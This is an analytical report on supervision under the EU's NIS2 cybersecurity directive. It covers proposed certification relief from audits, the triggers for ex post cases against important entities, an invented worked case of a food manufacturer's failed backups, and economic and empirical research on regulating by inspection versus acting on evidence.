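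The case for the change is strongest for companies that work in several countries. An energy group with operations in four member states may answer to four authorities, each of which can order its own audit of the same backup procedures. One certificate could replace all four audits. This would work only if the requirements were the same everywhere, so the Commission also proposes to bar member states from adding their own technical requirements where it has adopted detailed EU rules on security measures. According to Karniyevich, this would in effect move the definition of core security controls to EU level.

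Authorities would save some work too. In the invented programme above, staff spent 250 of their 1,710 days on audit reports. If every high-risk and medium-risk entity held a certificate covering all the requirements, the authority could spend those days on inspections or on the low-risk category. The saving for companies is harder to estimate, because they would no longer pay for the audits but would presumably pay for the certification and its renewal.

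However, an authority would lose the choice of what auditors examine and when. Suppose the water utility obtains a certificate in March and connects its pump controls to a new remote maintenance service in June. The assessors approved the system as it was in March. The authority may want auditors to examine the new connection, but it couldn't order a targeted audit of access control if the certificate covers that subject. It would have to send its own inspectors or, because the utility is an essential entity, order an ad hoc audit, which the proposal would still allow.

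At the food manufacturer, the authority could not order even an ad hoc audit. Article 33 provides only for targeted audits, and the certificate would block those on every requirement it covered. When an authority opens a case against an important entity, it already has some reason to think that the company is breaking the rules. An audit would be most useful at that point, and a certificate from before the problem arose deserves least weight. The authority could still inspect the manufacturer, but it would have to supply the experts itself, whereas the manufacturer would have paid for an independent audit.

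Under the draft, the bar applies where the certificate "demonstrates compliance", so an authority could argue that a certificate no longer does so once there is good evidence of a breach. The company would answer that the certificate was still valid. The legislators could avoid the dispute by letting the protection lapse after a significant incident, or whenever an authority has evidence against the certified company.

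Another risk of widespread certification is that the same assessment could overlook the same weakness in thousands of companies, and none of their authorities may be looking for it. Auditors from different firms, working on different questions, tend to miss different things. Random checks would again be a safeguard, but only among essential entities.

Companies already pay the independent bodies that carry out targeted audits, so a badly supervised auditor would have the same temptation to be lenient as a badly supervised certifier. The common objection to certificates, that assessors may favour the companies that pay them, therefore has less force here.

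Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) describes certification under the wider package as a voluntary way to show compliance. However, the proposed Article 24(4) would let member states require essential and important entities to obtain a certificate. Important entities, which today need not systematically document their compliance, might then have to do so for an assessor. A government could therefore introduce something close to ex ante checks for important entities without sending inspectors.

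Member states generally liked that certification would be voluntary when they discussed the package, according to the Council of the European Union's May *Progress report* (2026). They also wanted a larger role in the certification process and questioned some of the deadlines. The report records no view on the audit relief, because the Council's working party was due to begin reading the NIS2 amendments only at the end of that month. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, welcomed the amendments but called them a minimal response to companies' concerns, and asked for a certification framework useful in practice.

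Certification has been of limited use so far, and the European Commission describes implementation of the existing framework as "stalled". Under its proposal, a new scheme should normally take 12 months to develop. The audit relief therefore depends on the legislators adopting the amendments and on a cyber posture scheme that has not yet been written.

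## What is enough to open a case against an important entity?

Under Article 33(1) of NIS2, an authority can begin ex post supervision of an important entity when it has "evidence, indication or information" that the entity "allegedly does not comply" with the directive. The material does not have to prove a breach, so an email from a former employee may be enough to open a case.

### The wording of Article 33(1)

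NIS2 joins "evidence", "indication" and "information" with "or", so the weakest of the three is enough. It does not define these terms. In ordinary language, an auditor's report on a company's unprotected servers would be evidence, the company's customer records for sale on a criminal website would be an indication, and the former employee's email would be information.

NIS1 set a higher bar for digital service providers, which it supervised only ex post. Authorities had to receive evidence of a breach before they could act. *Ett starkt skydd för nätverks- och informationssystem* (Regeringen, 2025), the Swedish bill to carry NIS2 into national law, lowers the test from a "well-founded reason" to assume a breach to a "reason to assume" one, because NIS2 no longer requires evidence that a breach has occurred. The old test, which an official inquiry wanted to keep, required information that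 gave objective support for a breach.

The Swedish parliament's defence committee endorsed the bill in *Ett starkt skydd för nätverks- och informationssystem* (Försvarsutskottet, 2025). The resulting Cybersecurity Act (Svensk författningssamling, 2025) refers to the bill. Swedish lawyers use such bills to interpret laws, but the government's reading does not bind authorities in other countries.

The word "allegedly" lets an authority open a case before anyone has established a breach. Nobody has to make a formal accusation, and a newspaper article can trigger a case even if it doesn't mention NIS2. Under recital 122, the authority itself must judge that the material suggests "potential infringements".

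Once the material suggests that an important entity may not be complying with NIS2, Article 33(1) requires member states to ensure that the authority acts, but only "where necessary". The authority might find that the entity has already corrected the fault, or that another report deserves attention first. It therefore has to judge both whether the material points to a breach and whether it needs to act.

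During the consultation on the Swedish law, Mid Sweden University asked what the test meant and whether an authority had to explain why it had opened a case. The government left the meaning of the test for the authority to assess in each case. On whether the authority had to give reasons, the government pointed to general administrative law, which normally requires a decision that noticeably affects someone to state the rules applied and the decisive circumstances.

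An authority needs little to open a case, but the trigger has to concern a particular entity and a possible breach. A company's size, its sector or the fact that nobody has ever inspected it does not suggest a breach. A message that "security there is a joke" gives the authority little to work with. A message that engineers logged in from home with only a password until March is more useful, because it identifies a duty the company may have neglected and lets the authority ask a precise question.

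### Where the material may come from

Recital 122 lists several possible sources. The examples below are invented.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Another authority | A data protection authority investigating a leak finds that a company never closed former employees' accounts |
| Another entity | A supermarket chain reports that a supplier refuses to install security updates |
| A citizen | A former employee describes the password-only logins |
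| The media | A newspaper reports that a factory could not restore its systems after an attack |
| Public information | A company's job advertisement names a control system that has received no updates for years |
| The authority's own work | Inspectors at an electricity supplier find that an important entity has shared its login details for a joint system |

The list also includes "other sources", so it excludes almost nothing. In a draft of the recital, the Council of the European Union referred to "evidence or any indication or information". The final text omits the word "any", but the list is so open that the omission can hardly matter.

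Information may also come from abroad. Under Article 37, an authority in one member state can ask its counterpart in another to take supervisory measures, and the second authority can refuse only on limited grounds.

### Incident reports

A company must report its significant incidents, and its report may describe the failure that let the attackers in. Article 23(1) provides that "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability". A company might take this as a promise that the authority will not use the report against it.

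The word "mere" supports the opposite reading, because the sentence protects the act of notifying and does not mention the facts in the notification. Suppose the food manufacturer writes in its final report that attackers used the account of someone who left two years ago. The authority has now learned of a possible failure to control access, and the duty to control access existed before the report. Recital 122 also allows triggers to emerge from an authority's ordinary tasks, which can include receiving reports.

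The Swedish government named incident reporting as one way an authority may get reason to assume a breach of the rules. ILR has warned that it may question important entities about their security after an incident, which is consistent with that view.

An incident alone is weaker grounds for a case, because a company can suffer one without having broken any rule. A significant incident can justify an ad hoc audit of an essential entity, but Article 33, which covers important entities, has no equivalent provision. In their case, something about the incident must also suggest that the entity broke a rule.

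Teracom, a Swedish broadcasting network operator, asked that reporting an incident not lead automatically to supervision and sanctions. The government replied that it could not say in general when a reported incident should lead to them. Much will depend on which report the authority has. The early warning usually contains too little to suggest a breach, while the final report has to give the likely cause.

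If companies expect a frank report to lead to an inspection, they have a reason to describe causes vaguely or to persuade themselves that an incident was not significant. But failing to notify a significant incident is itself a serious infringement, and customers or staff may reveal the incident anyway.

Companies that report voluntarily, as they might after a near miss such as an attack they stopped in time, have stronger protection. Under Article 30(2), a voluntary report must not result in "any additional obligations" that the company would not otherwise have had. The manufacturer could argue that having to answer an information request prompted by its report is such an obligation. The authority could reply that every important entity must answer requests when there is a trigger, so the report created no new duty. NIS2 does not settle the point. The manufacturer's reading would encourage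 more candour, but it would also let a company shield a fault by reporting it first.

A supervisor may also never see the report. Article 23 requires an authority that receives a report to forward it to the CSIRT, but it doesn't require a CSIRT to forward reports to the authority. Under Article 13, the two bodies have only a general duty to cooperate. Tillväxtverket, the Swedish agency for economic and regional growth, warned that supervisors might learn too little about incidents if all reports went to the CSIRT. The government agreed that supervisors needed to know about incidents, but it left the choice of recipient to later rules.

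### Scans by a CSIRT

Suppose one of the CSIRT's routine scans of internet-facing systems shows that the manufacturer's remote-access server lacks an update issued four months earlier. The CSIRT tells the manufacturer, as Article 11(3) provides. NIS2 does not state whether the CSIRT may also tell the supervisors.

Recital 122 supports passing the finding on, because it accepts information from other authorities and from a competent authority's other activities. Where the CSIRT is part of the competent authority, that authority already has the information.

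The argument against opening a case on a scan result is that the scans are meant to find weak systems and "inform the entities concerned". CSIRTs must also ensure that their operations are confidential and trustworthy. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council suggested that countries could separate a CSIRT's work from supervision inside the same institution, so that companies trust the CSIRT. If authorities could open a case on any scan result, they would in effect be routinely checking every important entity, which is hard to reconcile with a "light, ex post only" regime.

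Regeringen noted that a CSIRT is not necessarily a supervisory body and that its scans therefore have a different purpose from a supervisor's. It did not decide whether a CSIRT may hand over the results, because the bill did not cover the CSIRT's powers.

A supervisor cannot use its own security scan to find the evidence it needs to open a case, because Article 33 allows the scan only after something has triggered supervision. Under the Swedish bill, the scan also gives the authority access to the company's systems. The authority must involve the company and may use intrusive methods if it keeps disruption to a minimum.

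The CSIRT's findings also matter. Article 21 requires proportionate measures, and a company that meets this standard can still have a weakness. An update missing a week after its release is little evidence of a breach. If the CSIRT warns a manufacturer in May and again in June, and finds the same gap in September, the manufacturer has apparently neglected a known flaw. Member states could reasonably allow CSIRTs to report ignored warnings while keeping first results confidential, but they would have to write that rule themselves.

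The same uncertainty affects reports from security researchers. Under Article 12, anyone can report a vulnerability anonymously to a coordinating CSIRT, which must follow it up and protect the person's identity. That procedure exists to get flaws repaired, so a researcher who wants a case opened would do better to write to the authority directly.

### A questionnaire to every company in a sector

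An authority might want to ask all 300 food manufacturers in its country how they protect their backups. If it uses its power to demand answers, it appears to need some sign that each manufacturer has broken the rules, because Article 33(2) lists information requests among the ex post measures and Article 33(1) refers to material about "an important entity", in the singular. Evidence of weak security across the sector would not suggest that any particular manufacturer had broken the rules.

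A voluntary survey avoids the problem because the authority exercises no power over anyone. The Swedish government supports such work in general terms, saying that preventive work can take place outside a supervisory case and address many organisations at once. Refusing to take part should not justify opening a case, since a company breaks no rule by declining. An answer might, though, because a manufacturer that ticks "we keep no backups" has given the authority information about a possible breach. An authority that mainly wants honest answers could collect them anonymously.

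Some groups fall between these two cases. Suppose the authority learns that 40 manufacturers use the same remote-access product, and that its default settings leave out multi-factor authentication. The authority then knows that each manufacturer uses the product, but not whether it changed the settings. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this is an "indication". Asking each manufacturer one short question would be easier to defend than asking all 40 for their complete security policies.

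Article 5 permits stricter national rules, so a country could try to authorise compulsory surveys of important entities. Companies would probably object that such surveys reintroduce supervision in advance, which recital 122 reserves for essential entities.

### Records that nobody required

Under Recital 122, important entities do not have to document their compliance systematically. But once a case is open, a company has to show what it did months earlier, using whatever records it happened to keep.

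Official texts are inconsistent about whether important entities should document their compliance. The Council's draft recital stated that they "should not document systematically" their compliance, which could be read as advice against doing so. In the final version, they should not "be required to" do so. ENISA's *Supervision of entities in scope*, a one-page diagram, lists "Evidence compliance" as a task for both essential and important entities.

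The final recital and ENISA's diagram are compatible if "systematically" refers to keeping a standing file with proof for every legal requirement. An important entity does not need such a file, but it still needs the written policies that Article 21 requires, and it would be unwise to discard the records that its security work produces anyway.

| What a careful company keeps | What an investigator may be unable to establish without it |
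|---|---|
| Dated versions of the risk analysis and policies | Which rules applied on the day of an incident |
| Board minutes and training records | Whether directors approved the measures beforehand |
| Results of backup and restore tests | Whether the backups worked last spring |
| Reviews of access rights | Who could enter a system at the time |
| Records of updates and system changes | When the company fixed a known flaw |
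| Correspondence with suppliers about security | Whether the company checked a supplier before relying on it |
| An incident log with times | Whether the company met the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines |

An investigator can test today's backups but will learn little from that about the backups of six months ago. Interviews help only as far as people remember correctly, and many systems overwrite their own logs. The authority may be able to compare its findings on an essential entity with documents from earlier requests and audits. It will often have no such documents for an important entity, so the company's own records matter more there, although important entities have a lighter duty to keep them.

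NIS2 does not specify who bears the risk when records are missing. Recital 127 mentions the presumption of innocence, which suggests that the authority has to establish the breach. But if a company's policy requires monthly tests and there are no records for five months, an authority may reasonably infer that the tests were not run in those months. Whether it could fine the company on that inference alone is uncertain. A company that wrote the missing records afterwards would be in a much worse position, because giving false information about security measures is a serious infringement in every case.

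### From a newspaper report to a fine

Suppose the frozen food manufacturer, which has an annual turnover of EUR 300 million, stops testing its backups in March. On 4 August, attackers encrypt its systems, and production stops for nine days. On 14 September, a local newspaper reports the stoppage and quotes an unnamed employee who says the backups failed.

The authority asks the CSIRT whether the manufacturer reported the incident and learns that it did not. A nine-day stoppage looks like a severe disruption, so the authority has information suggesting two breaches: inadequate backups and a failure to notify. If the newspaper had mentioned only "computer problems" lasting an afternoon, the authority would have had much less reason to investigate further.

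On 18 September, the authority sends the manufacturer an information request for the backup policy in force in August, a year of test results, the incident log and a plan of the network. NIS2 sets no deadline for the answer, and the authority allows three weeks.

If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the log, Swedish authorities can threaten a financial penalty, although they should first seek voluntary cooperation. The Swedish government cautions that the threat may conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself under the European Convention on Human Rights if the suspected breach is comparable to a criminal charge.

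In this case the manufacturer answers. Its policy requires a restore test every month, but the last recorded test was in February. The log shows that staff discovered the attack at 6.40 on 4 August, so the deadlines for the early warning and the incident notification had both passed by the morning of 7 August.

The authority could rely on the documents, but it wants to know why the backups failed, so it has an independent firm carry out a targeted audit of the manufacturer's backup and recovery systems. The gap in the test records gives it a good reason. In Sweden an authority needs "special reasons" for such an audit, and the government's example is a circumstance found during supervision that calls for closer examination. Under the directive, the manufacturer normally pays for the audit. In Sweden the authority pays, because the government thought the audit itself was enough of a burden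 on the audited entity.

The auditors find that the backup copies were on the same network as the original files, which allowed the attackers to encrypt both. The network plan, dated May, shows that this was already the case before the attack. The auditors cannot establish whether anyone tested the backups between March and July. A technician recalls running two tests, but nobody recorded them.

In December, the authority sends the manufacturer its preliminary findings that the manufacturer appears to have neglected its backups and failed to report a significant incident. The manufacturer has four weeks to comment. It argues that recital 122 freed it from documenting every test, and it repeats the technician's account. The authority drops its claim that nobody tested the backups. It keeps its findings on where the copies were stored, which the network plan proves, and on the missing notification,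 which the manufacturer does not dispute.

In January, the authority orders the manufacturer to keep one copy of its backups disconnected from the network by 31 March and to submit the overdue incident report.

At this turnover, the maximum fine is EUR 7 million in a country that sets its maximum no higher than NIS2 requires. The manufacturer's failure to notify counts heavily against it. Its cooperation, its clean record and any repairs it made before the order count in its favour. NIS2 has no formula for converting these factors into a sum, and the authority may decide that the order is enough without a fine.

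### Breaches that leave no outward sign

The case began because attackers struck, production stopped and an employee talked to a journalist. Without the attack, the backups could have gone untested for years. Other breaches are just as hard to detect. Former employees may keep their access, directors may skip their training, and intruders may copy files without causing any disruption that customers or staff would notice.

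Relying mostly on incident reports could also lead an authority to spend its time on companies with good monitoring, because they detect more incidents and have more to report. A company with poor monitoring may sincerely believe that nothing has happened.

Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, the Swedish radiation safety authority, objected during the consultation that requiring a well-founded reason would make preventive work difficult, because it would largely limit supervisors to checks after the event. The government answered that even with such a requirement, authorities could do preventive work with many organisations outside individual cases. Guidance and training can help companies that want to comply and do not know how, but the authority cannot use them to find out which companies have ignored the advice.

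Scans by a CSIRT reveal some hidden faults, but only in systems that face the internet. Business customers can also ask about internal systems. A hospital group that buys meals from the manufacturer must consider its suppliers' cybersecurity practices under Article 21, and it can ask for restore-test results before signing a contract, without needing a trigger. But if the answer is poor, the hospital group is more likely to demand improvements or change supplier than to inform the authority.

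Evidence of a fault like the untested backups would most likely come from an employee who knows about it, knows which authority to contact and is willing to take the risk. Where a hidden failure would do unusual harm, the government can make the company an essential entity if it meets one of the grounds for designation. Inspectors could then ask for its test records without waiting for an employee's report or any other evidence of a problem.

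## Why inspect one class in advance and the other only on evidence?

In recital 122 of NIS2, the European Parliament and Council explain that the two regimes are meant to ensure a "fair balance of obligations" for companies and authorities. In practice this is largely an argument about workload, since regular checks take up inspectors' time and oblige companies to keep proof of what they do. The strength of this argument depends on what authorities miss by waiting for evidence, which economists have studied mostly in fields other than cybersecurity.

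### The light-touch regime under NIS1

NIS1 already divided companies into two groups. Authorities could ask operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, for documents and proof at any time. They could act on digital service providers, meaning online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, only when they had evidence of a breach. The EU's legislators justified this "light-touch" regime by the nature of digital services, which companies often provide across borders without physical infrastructure in the countries they serve.

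European Commission officials visited member states in 2019 and 2020 to find out how this had worked, and interviewed 154 public and private entities and 117 competent authorities. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), published with its proposal for NIS2, describes weak supervision of both groups. Most authorities did not know the names of the digital service providers they were responsible for, and a large majority of these providers faced no compliance checks.

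Operators of essential services were supervised only somewhat differently. Many member states made little use of their powers over them, and systematic compliance checks were even rarer. The maximum fine ranged from about EUR 1,400 in one country to EUR 5 million in another, with a median of around EUR 100,000. The Commission knew of no case in which an authority had imposed a penalty.

The Commission concluded that ex post supervision of digital service providers had not been effective, mainly because authorities had no overview of the providers, the rules on jurisdiction were unclear, and supervision and enforcement were weak and differed between countries. It did not name waiting for evidence as a main cause. NIS1 is therefore a poor test of either method, since an authority that doesn't know a company exists will not inspect it under either one, and the operators' experience shows that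 a power to inspect in advance achieves little if nobody uses it.

NIS2 addresses all three causes through registration, clearer rules on jurisdiction and a common minimum list of powers. It also abolishes the old grouping, which recital 6 calls "obsolete" because it did not reflect how important each service was. Cloud providers moved to the stricter class because hospitals and power companies depend on them.

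But NIS2 kept the lighter regime for marketplaces and search engines and extended it to sectors such as food and waste management. The old justification did not cover the new sectors, because inspectors can easily visit a site such as a frozen food factory. The legislators therefore justified the lighter regime by the burden of supervision instead.

### Three ways to draw the line

The Commission considered leaving NIS1 unchanged, issuing guidance, making limited amendments and writing a new directive. Under the limited amendments, cloud services and some other digital providers would have faced the same supervision as operators of essential services. The proposal it published in December 2020, COM(2020) 823, was for a new directive with a general size rule and two new classes of entity.

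In that proposal, a company's class depended mainly on its sector. Size determined whether most companies were covered, but a medium-sized hospital was as essential as a large one. The following September, the member states discussed a very different rule in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on the scope of the NIS 2 Directive* (2021), a working text for negotiations. It would have merged the two lists of sectors. Large companies on the merged list would have been essential, and medium-sized ones would generally have been important. The final directive uses both sector and size.

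The three rules would have sorted the five organisations from earlier in this report as follows.

| Organisation | Commission proposal, 2020 | Presidency draft, 2021 | NIS2 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier, 300 staff | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Hospital, 120 staff | Essential | Important | Important |
| Food manufacturer, 5,000 staff | Important | Essential | Important |
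| Very large online marketplace | Important | Essential | Important |
| DNS provider, five staff | Essential | Essential | Essential |

Neither the food manufacturer nor the hospital has regular audits now, though the manufacturer would have had them under the 2021 draft and the hospital under the 2020 proposal. The proposal, the draft and the final text all have the same basic division between ex ante and ex post supervision, but the companies on each side changed considerably. The negotiators seem to have agreed that some companies should have lighter supervision before they agreed which ones.

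The Presidency also wanted to ease the work of supervising essential entities. Its draft introduced the risk categories that survive in recital 124.

### The authorities' workload

The Commission estimated that its proposal would cover about 110,000 medium-sized and large organisations, about 67,000 of them essential and 43,000 important. Under NIS1, member states had identified 15,676 operators of essential services, 10,897 of them in Finland. Most countries would therefore go from supervising at most a few hundred organisations to supervising thousands.

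In a survey for the European Commission, 63 per cent of responding authorities reported that they were already short of staff. In the few countries with detailed figures, only about 15 to 20 per cent of an authority's staff worked on supervision, while 30 to 50 per cent dealt with incidents. The Commission expected authorities to need 20 to 30 per cent more resources under the new directive, mainly for supervision, and 30 to 40 per cent more under the limited amendments.

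By a rough calculation, even the larger budget would have left each supervisor with more entities to oversee than under NIS1, counting only the essential ones. Suppose an authority has 100 staff, 20 of them supervisors, and hires 30 more people who all work on supervision. It then has two and a half times as many supervisors. But across the EU, the essential class in the 2020 proposal was more than four times as large as the whole group of operators under NIS1.

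The workload was therefore a real constraint, but the Commission's estimates do not show how much the split between essential and important entities reduces it. The new directive looked cheaper to run than the limited amendments partly because it excluded most small companies and no longer required authorities to identify operators one by one. The Commission did not separate these savings from those of supervising important entities only on evidence.

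Its figures for the two classes also predate the final rule. Medium-sized companies in the most critical sectors, like the hospital, moved from the essential to the important class during the negotiations, so the essential class should be smaller than 67,000 and the important class larger than 43,000.

In recital 15, the Parliament and Council describe a balance between security duties and the "administrative burden" of supervision. This leaves out the harm from faults that stay hidden because no inspector looks for them. The balance may well be right if such faults are rare at important entities or do little damage to anyone else, but if they are common and do serious damage, the staff time saved might not justify the harm.

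### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making people careful. Under liability, a company that causes harm pays for it afterwards. Under regulation, a public body sets requirements that apply whether or not any harm has occurred. Shavell identified four conditions that determine which works better. Outages at a water utility and a food manufacturer illustrate each one.

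He first considered who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its own activity better than any official can choose the right precautions itself, provided it expects to pay for the damage. This favours liability for much of cybersecurity, because the manufacturer's engineers know which machines depend on which server. The case for liability is less clear for external threats, because a national authority that receives incident reports from hundreds of companies may recognise a new method of attack before any one of them does.

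Liability also works only if the company can pay, because a company has little reason to care about the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. If the frozen food manufacturer stops production for a week, much of the loss is its own, and it can probably compensate its customers for the rest. A long failure of a city's water supply could cause losses far greater than the utility's assets. The five-person DNS provider, with a turnover of EUR 800,000, could also cause losses it can't pay for if thousands of websites depend on it.

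A company must also expect someone to hold it responsible. Shavell noted that a company may escape a lawsuit when the harm is spread over many people, appears long afterwards or is hard to trace to its cause. Outages often spread the harm. If 200,000 households go without water for a day, each may lose too little to sue. Even serious harm can be hard to trace. In September 2020, a patient died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go elsewhere. German prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused her death.

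The remaining condition is administrative cost, which favours liability. Liability creates legal costs only when harm occurs, whereas inspectors cost money every year, including at companies where nothing would ever have gone wrong. This argument is stronger when there are more companies and serious harm is rarer. Of the four conditions, this one is closest to the Commission's own reasoning about workload.

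Together, the conditions support advance checks at the water utility and make a reasonable case for waiting at the food manufacturer. They also fit the DNS provider's place in the stricter class and count against the Commission's 2026 proposal to remove small DNS providers from NIS2. The case for waiting is weaker at the infant formula factory, because its failure would harm families who have no contract with it.

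Ex post supervision under NIS2, however, differs from liability in Shavell's sense, because the authority can act before any harm occurs and fines go to the state rather than to those harmed. Shavell's conditions are most useful for judging how much harm a company would ignore if it thought nobody would check.

The Commission used a related argument about incentives to bring more companies under the law. Customers and suppliers bear some of the cost of an incident, so a company has reason to spend less on security than the total cost would justify. It can also rely on precautions taken by the businesses it is connected to. This argument applies to both important and essential entities, so on its own it is no reason to supervise them differently.

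### A worked example of deterrence

A simple way to judge whether supervision deters a company is to multiply the chance of detection by the penalty and compare the result with the cost of complying. The numbers here are invented, except for the maximum fines.

Suppose it costs the frozen food manufacturer EUR 120,000 a year to keep disconnected backups and test them every month, and the authority will fine it EUR 2 million if it discovers that the manufacturer has not done so. The maximum fine for this manufacturer, as in the earlier case, is EUR 7 million.

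| Chance of detection in a year | Expected fine at EUR 2 million | Expected fine at EUR 7 million | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | EUR 20,000 | EUR 70,000 | EUR 120,000 |
| 10 per cent | EUR 200,000 | EUR 700,000 | EUR 120,000 |

At a detection rate of 10 per cent, neglecting the backups costs more on average than it saves. At 1 per cent it saves money, even if the authority always imposes the maximum fine. The fine would have to reach EUR 12 million to remove that saving, which is also above the maximum for an essential entity of the same size. In this case, the difference between the two classes in the chance of detection matters much more than the difference in their maximum fines.

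With a fine of EUR 2 million, an entity breaks even at a detection rate of 6 per cent. An essential entity in the low-risk category of the programme described earlier had a 5 per cent chance of a random check each year. If that were its only risk of detection, it would be slightly better off neglecting its backups too.

The calculation leaves out the manufacturer's own losses from an attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack in which bad backups cause EUR 3 million of extra damage. The expected damage is EUR 150,000 a year, which is more than good backups cost, so a manufacturer that bore all of it would buy them without any supervision. If its customers bore EUR 2 million of the EUR 3 million, the manufacturer's own expected loss would be only EUR 50,000 a year. Adding the expected fine of EUR 20,000 at the 1 per cent rate gives EUR 70,000, which is still less than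 the backups cost. At the 10 per cent rate, the total is EUR 250,000, which is more than they cost.

It also treats detection as random and unrelated to attacks. Under ex post supervision, the two are closely linked, because an attack often reveals the fault. The fine may still frighten other companies into testing their backups, but the discovery comes too late for this manufacturer's customers.

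Real managers do not know their chance of detection either. Some overestimate it, and others have never thought about it. Many companies comply because they consider it right, because a customer insists, or because directors fear personal liability. Others fail to comply because they don't understand the rules, and a higher fine will not change that. The example therefore shows when a purely calculating company would neglect its duties, but it does not predict how many companies will.

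### How a few inspections can go further

If authorities cannot inspect every company often, they may get more from the same number of visits by treating companies differently. The environmental economist Winston Harrington showed how in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). He started from a puzzle in pollution control, where firms were thought to comply much of the time even though inspections were infrequent and violations rarely led to fines.

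In his model, an agency divides firms into two groups. It inspects one group rarely and treats it leniently, and inspects the other often and punishes it more. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and can return after an inspection finds that it complies. A firm in the strict group therefore has two reasons to comply, since it avoids a fine now and can return to the lenient group.

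In another invented example, compliance still costs EUR 120,000 a year, but the authority never fines more than EUR 200,000. Each year it inspects one in ten companies in the lenient group, without fining them, and half of those in the strict group. A company in the strict group returns to the lenient group after one clean inspection.

A company that always breaks the rules in the strict group pays an average of EUR 100,000 a year in fines. Complying costs more than that, so a company that considered only one year would keep breaking the rules. But if it complies, it leaves the strict group after two years on average, then spends an average of ten years in the lenient group before inspectors catch it again. It pays EUR 240,000 over those 12 years, or EUR 20,000 a year, so complying in the strict group is much cheaper.

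Under this scheme, the authority inspects the company once every six years on average. If it spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would be about EUR 33,000 a year and the company would never comply. With the two groups, the company complies in two years out of 12. This improvement is modest but requires no extra inspections, and the authority could increase compliance further by making it harder for the company to return to the lenient group.

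NIS2's two classes resemble the groups in Harrington's model, with one inspected often and the other seldom, but a company's conduct does not move it between them. A water utility stays in the essential class however careful it is, and a food manufacturer that commits an infringement stays in the important class unless its government has other grounds to designate it as essential. NIS2 therefore lacks the threat and reward of reclassification that produce the extra compliance in Harrington's model.

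Authorities can restore some of this among essential entities by using the risk categories. If a utility enters the high-risk category after a bad inspection and leaves it after a good one, its conduct affects how often it is inspected. Among important entities, the authority can follow up on a breach it has already found. Once that case is closed, it needs new grounds to inspect, and it is doubtful whether an old infringement would count.

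Regulators that rank firms by risk concentrate on the riskiest, although low-risk firms usually make up most of those they regulate. In *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012), Julia Black and Robert Baldwin argued that regulators still need a strategy for low-risk firms, because a rating can be wrong or out of date and many small risks can add up to a large one.

Both problems arise among important entities. A maker of frozen meals may become the main supplier to a country's hospitals without changing its size or sector. If forty manufacturers use the same badly configured remote-access product, the failure of any one might cause little harm, but an attacker could stop all of them in one night. A supervisor who treats each manufacturer as a separate small risk misses the weakness they share.

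Guidance, self-assessments and checks on a small random sample all cost less than full inspections of such firms. NIS2 lets authorities offer guidance, but it does not empower them to check important entities at random. As the earlier example showed, checking even 1 per cent of them would do little to deter a calculating company. The authority could still learn from those checks whether important entities as a whole are safe enough to justify light supervision.

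### Experiments with inspections

Economic models cannot show how companies actually respond to inspectors. This is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected companies often look worse than others even if the visits help. Researchers can avoid this problem when the companies to be inspected are chosen at random.

California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced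 employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

The California study is good evidence for routine checks. California also inspects workplaces after complaints and serious accidents, so the study comes close to testing what matters for NIS2, which is how much routine inspections add when regulators already respond to evidence. They reduced harm by a worthwhile amount. The result applies most directly to dangerous industries, though, so it supports inspecting water utilities more strongly than inspecting every company in the important class.

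*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a less encouraging result from a larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. For a randomly chosen group, they roughly doubled the number of inspections and assigned the extra visits at random instead of by the regulator's judgement. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

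The researchers' explanation was that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. The regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, so many of the extra violations that inspectors found had few consequences. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

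The Gujarat regulator did best when it followed its own information, but it could visit any plant at any time, on a suspicion or because plants of that type were usually dirty. Article 33 does not allow that. The result therefore fits the ranking of essential entities by risk much better than it fits ex post supervision, because the authority can choose which essential entities to visit without needing a trigger.

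The quality of the information also matters. Duflo and her colleagues found that even this regulator knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. A cybersecurity authority probably knows less about important entities, because it has no earlier inspections to draw on and untested backups, unlike smoke, can't be seen from outside.

Neither figure can be applied directly to cybersecurity. Workplace injuries are frequent enough to count, and workers report them to claim compensation, whereas serious cyber incidents are rare at any one company and some go unnoticed. An unguarded machine also stays just as dangerous until someone changes it, while attackers look for whatever weakness remains after an inspection. An inspection that makes a company fix its login system might reduce successful attacks by much more than 9 per cent,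 or it might only lead attackers to exploit another weakness.

### Evidence from cybersecurity itself

The Commission's evidence on supervision under NIS1 came mainly from interviews, consultations and surveys, which cannot isolate the effect of an inspection. Some of it is the opposite of what supporters of advance checks would expect. In the Commission's public consultation, respondents rated the resilience of digital service providers as medium to high, although hardly anyone supervised them. They gave some of the lowest ratings to health, transport and drinking water, where authorities had the power to inspect in advance.

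This does not mean that inspections make hospitals less secure. Digital companies employ more specialists, sell services that depend on working systems and were probably more secure before NIS1. They also rated themselves more highly than other respondents rated them. Few authorities used their powers systematically, so the comparison is mostly between two unsupervised groups.

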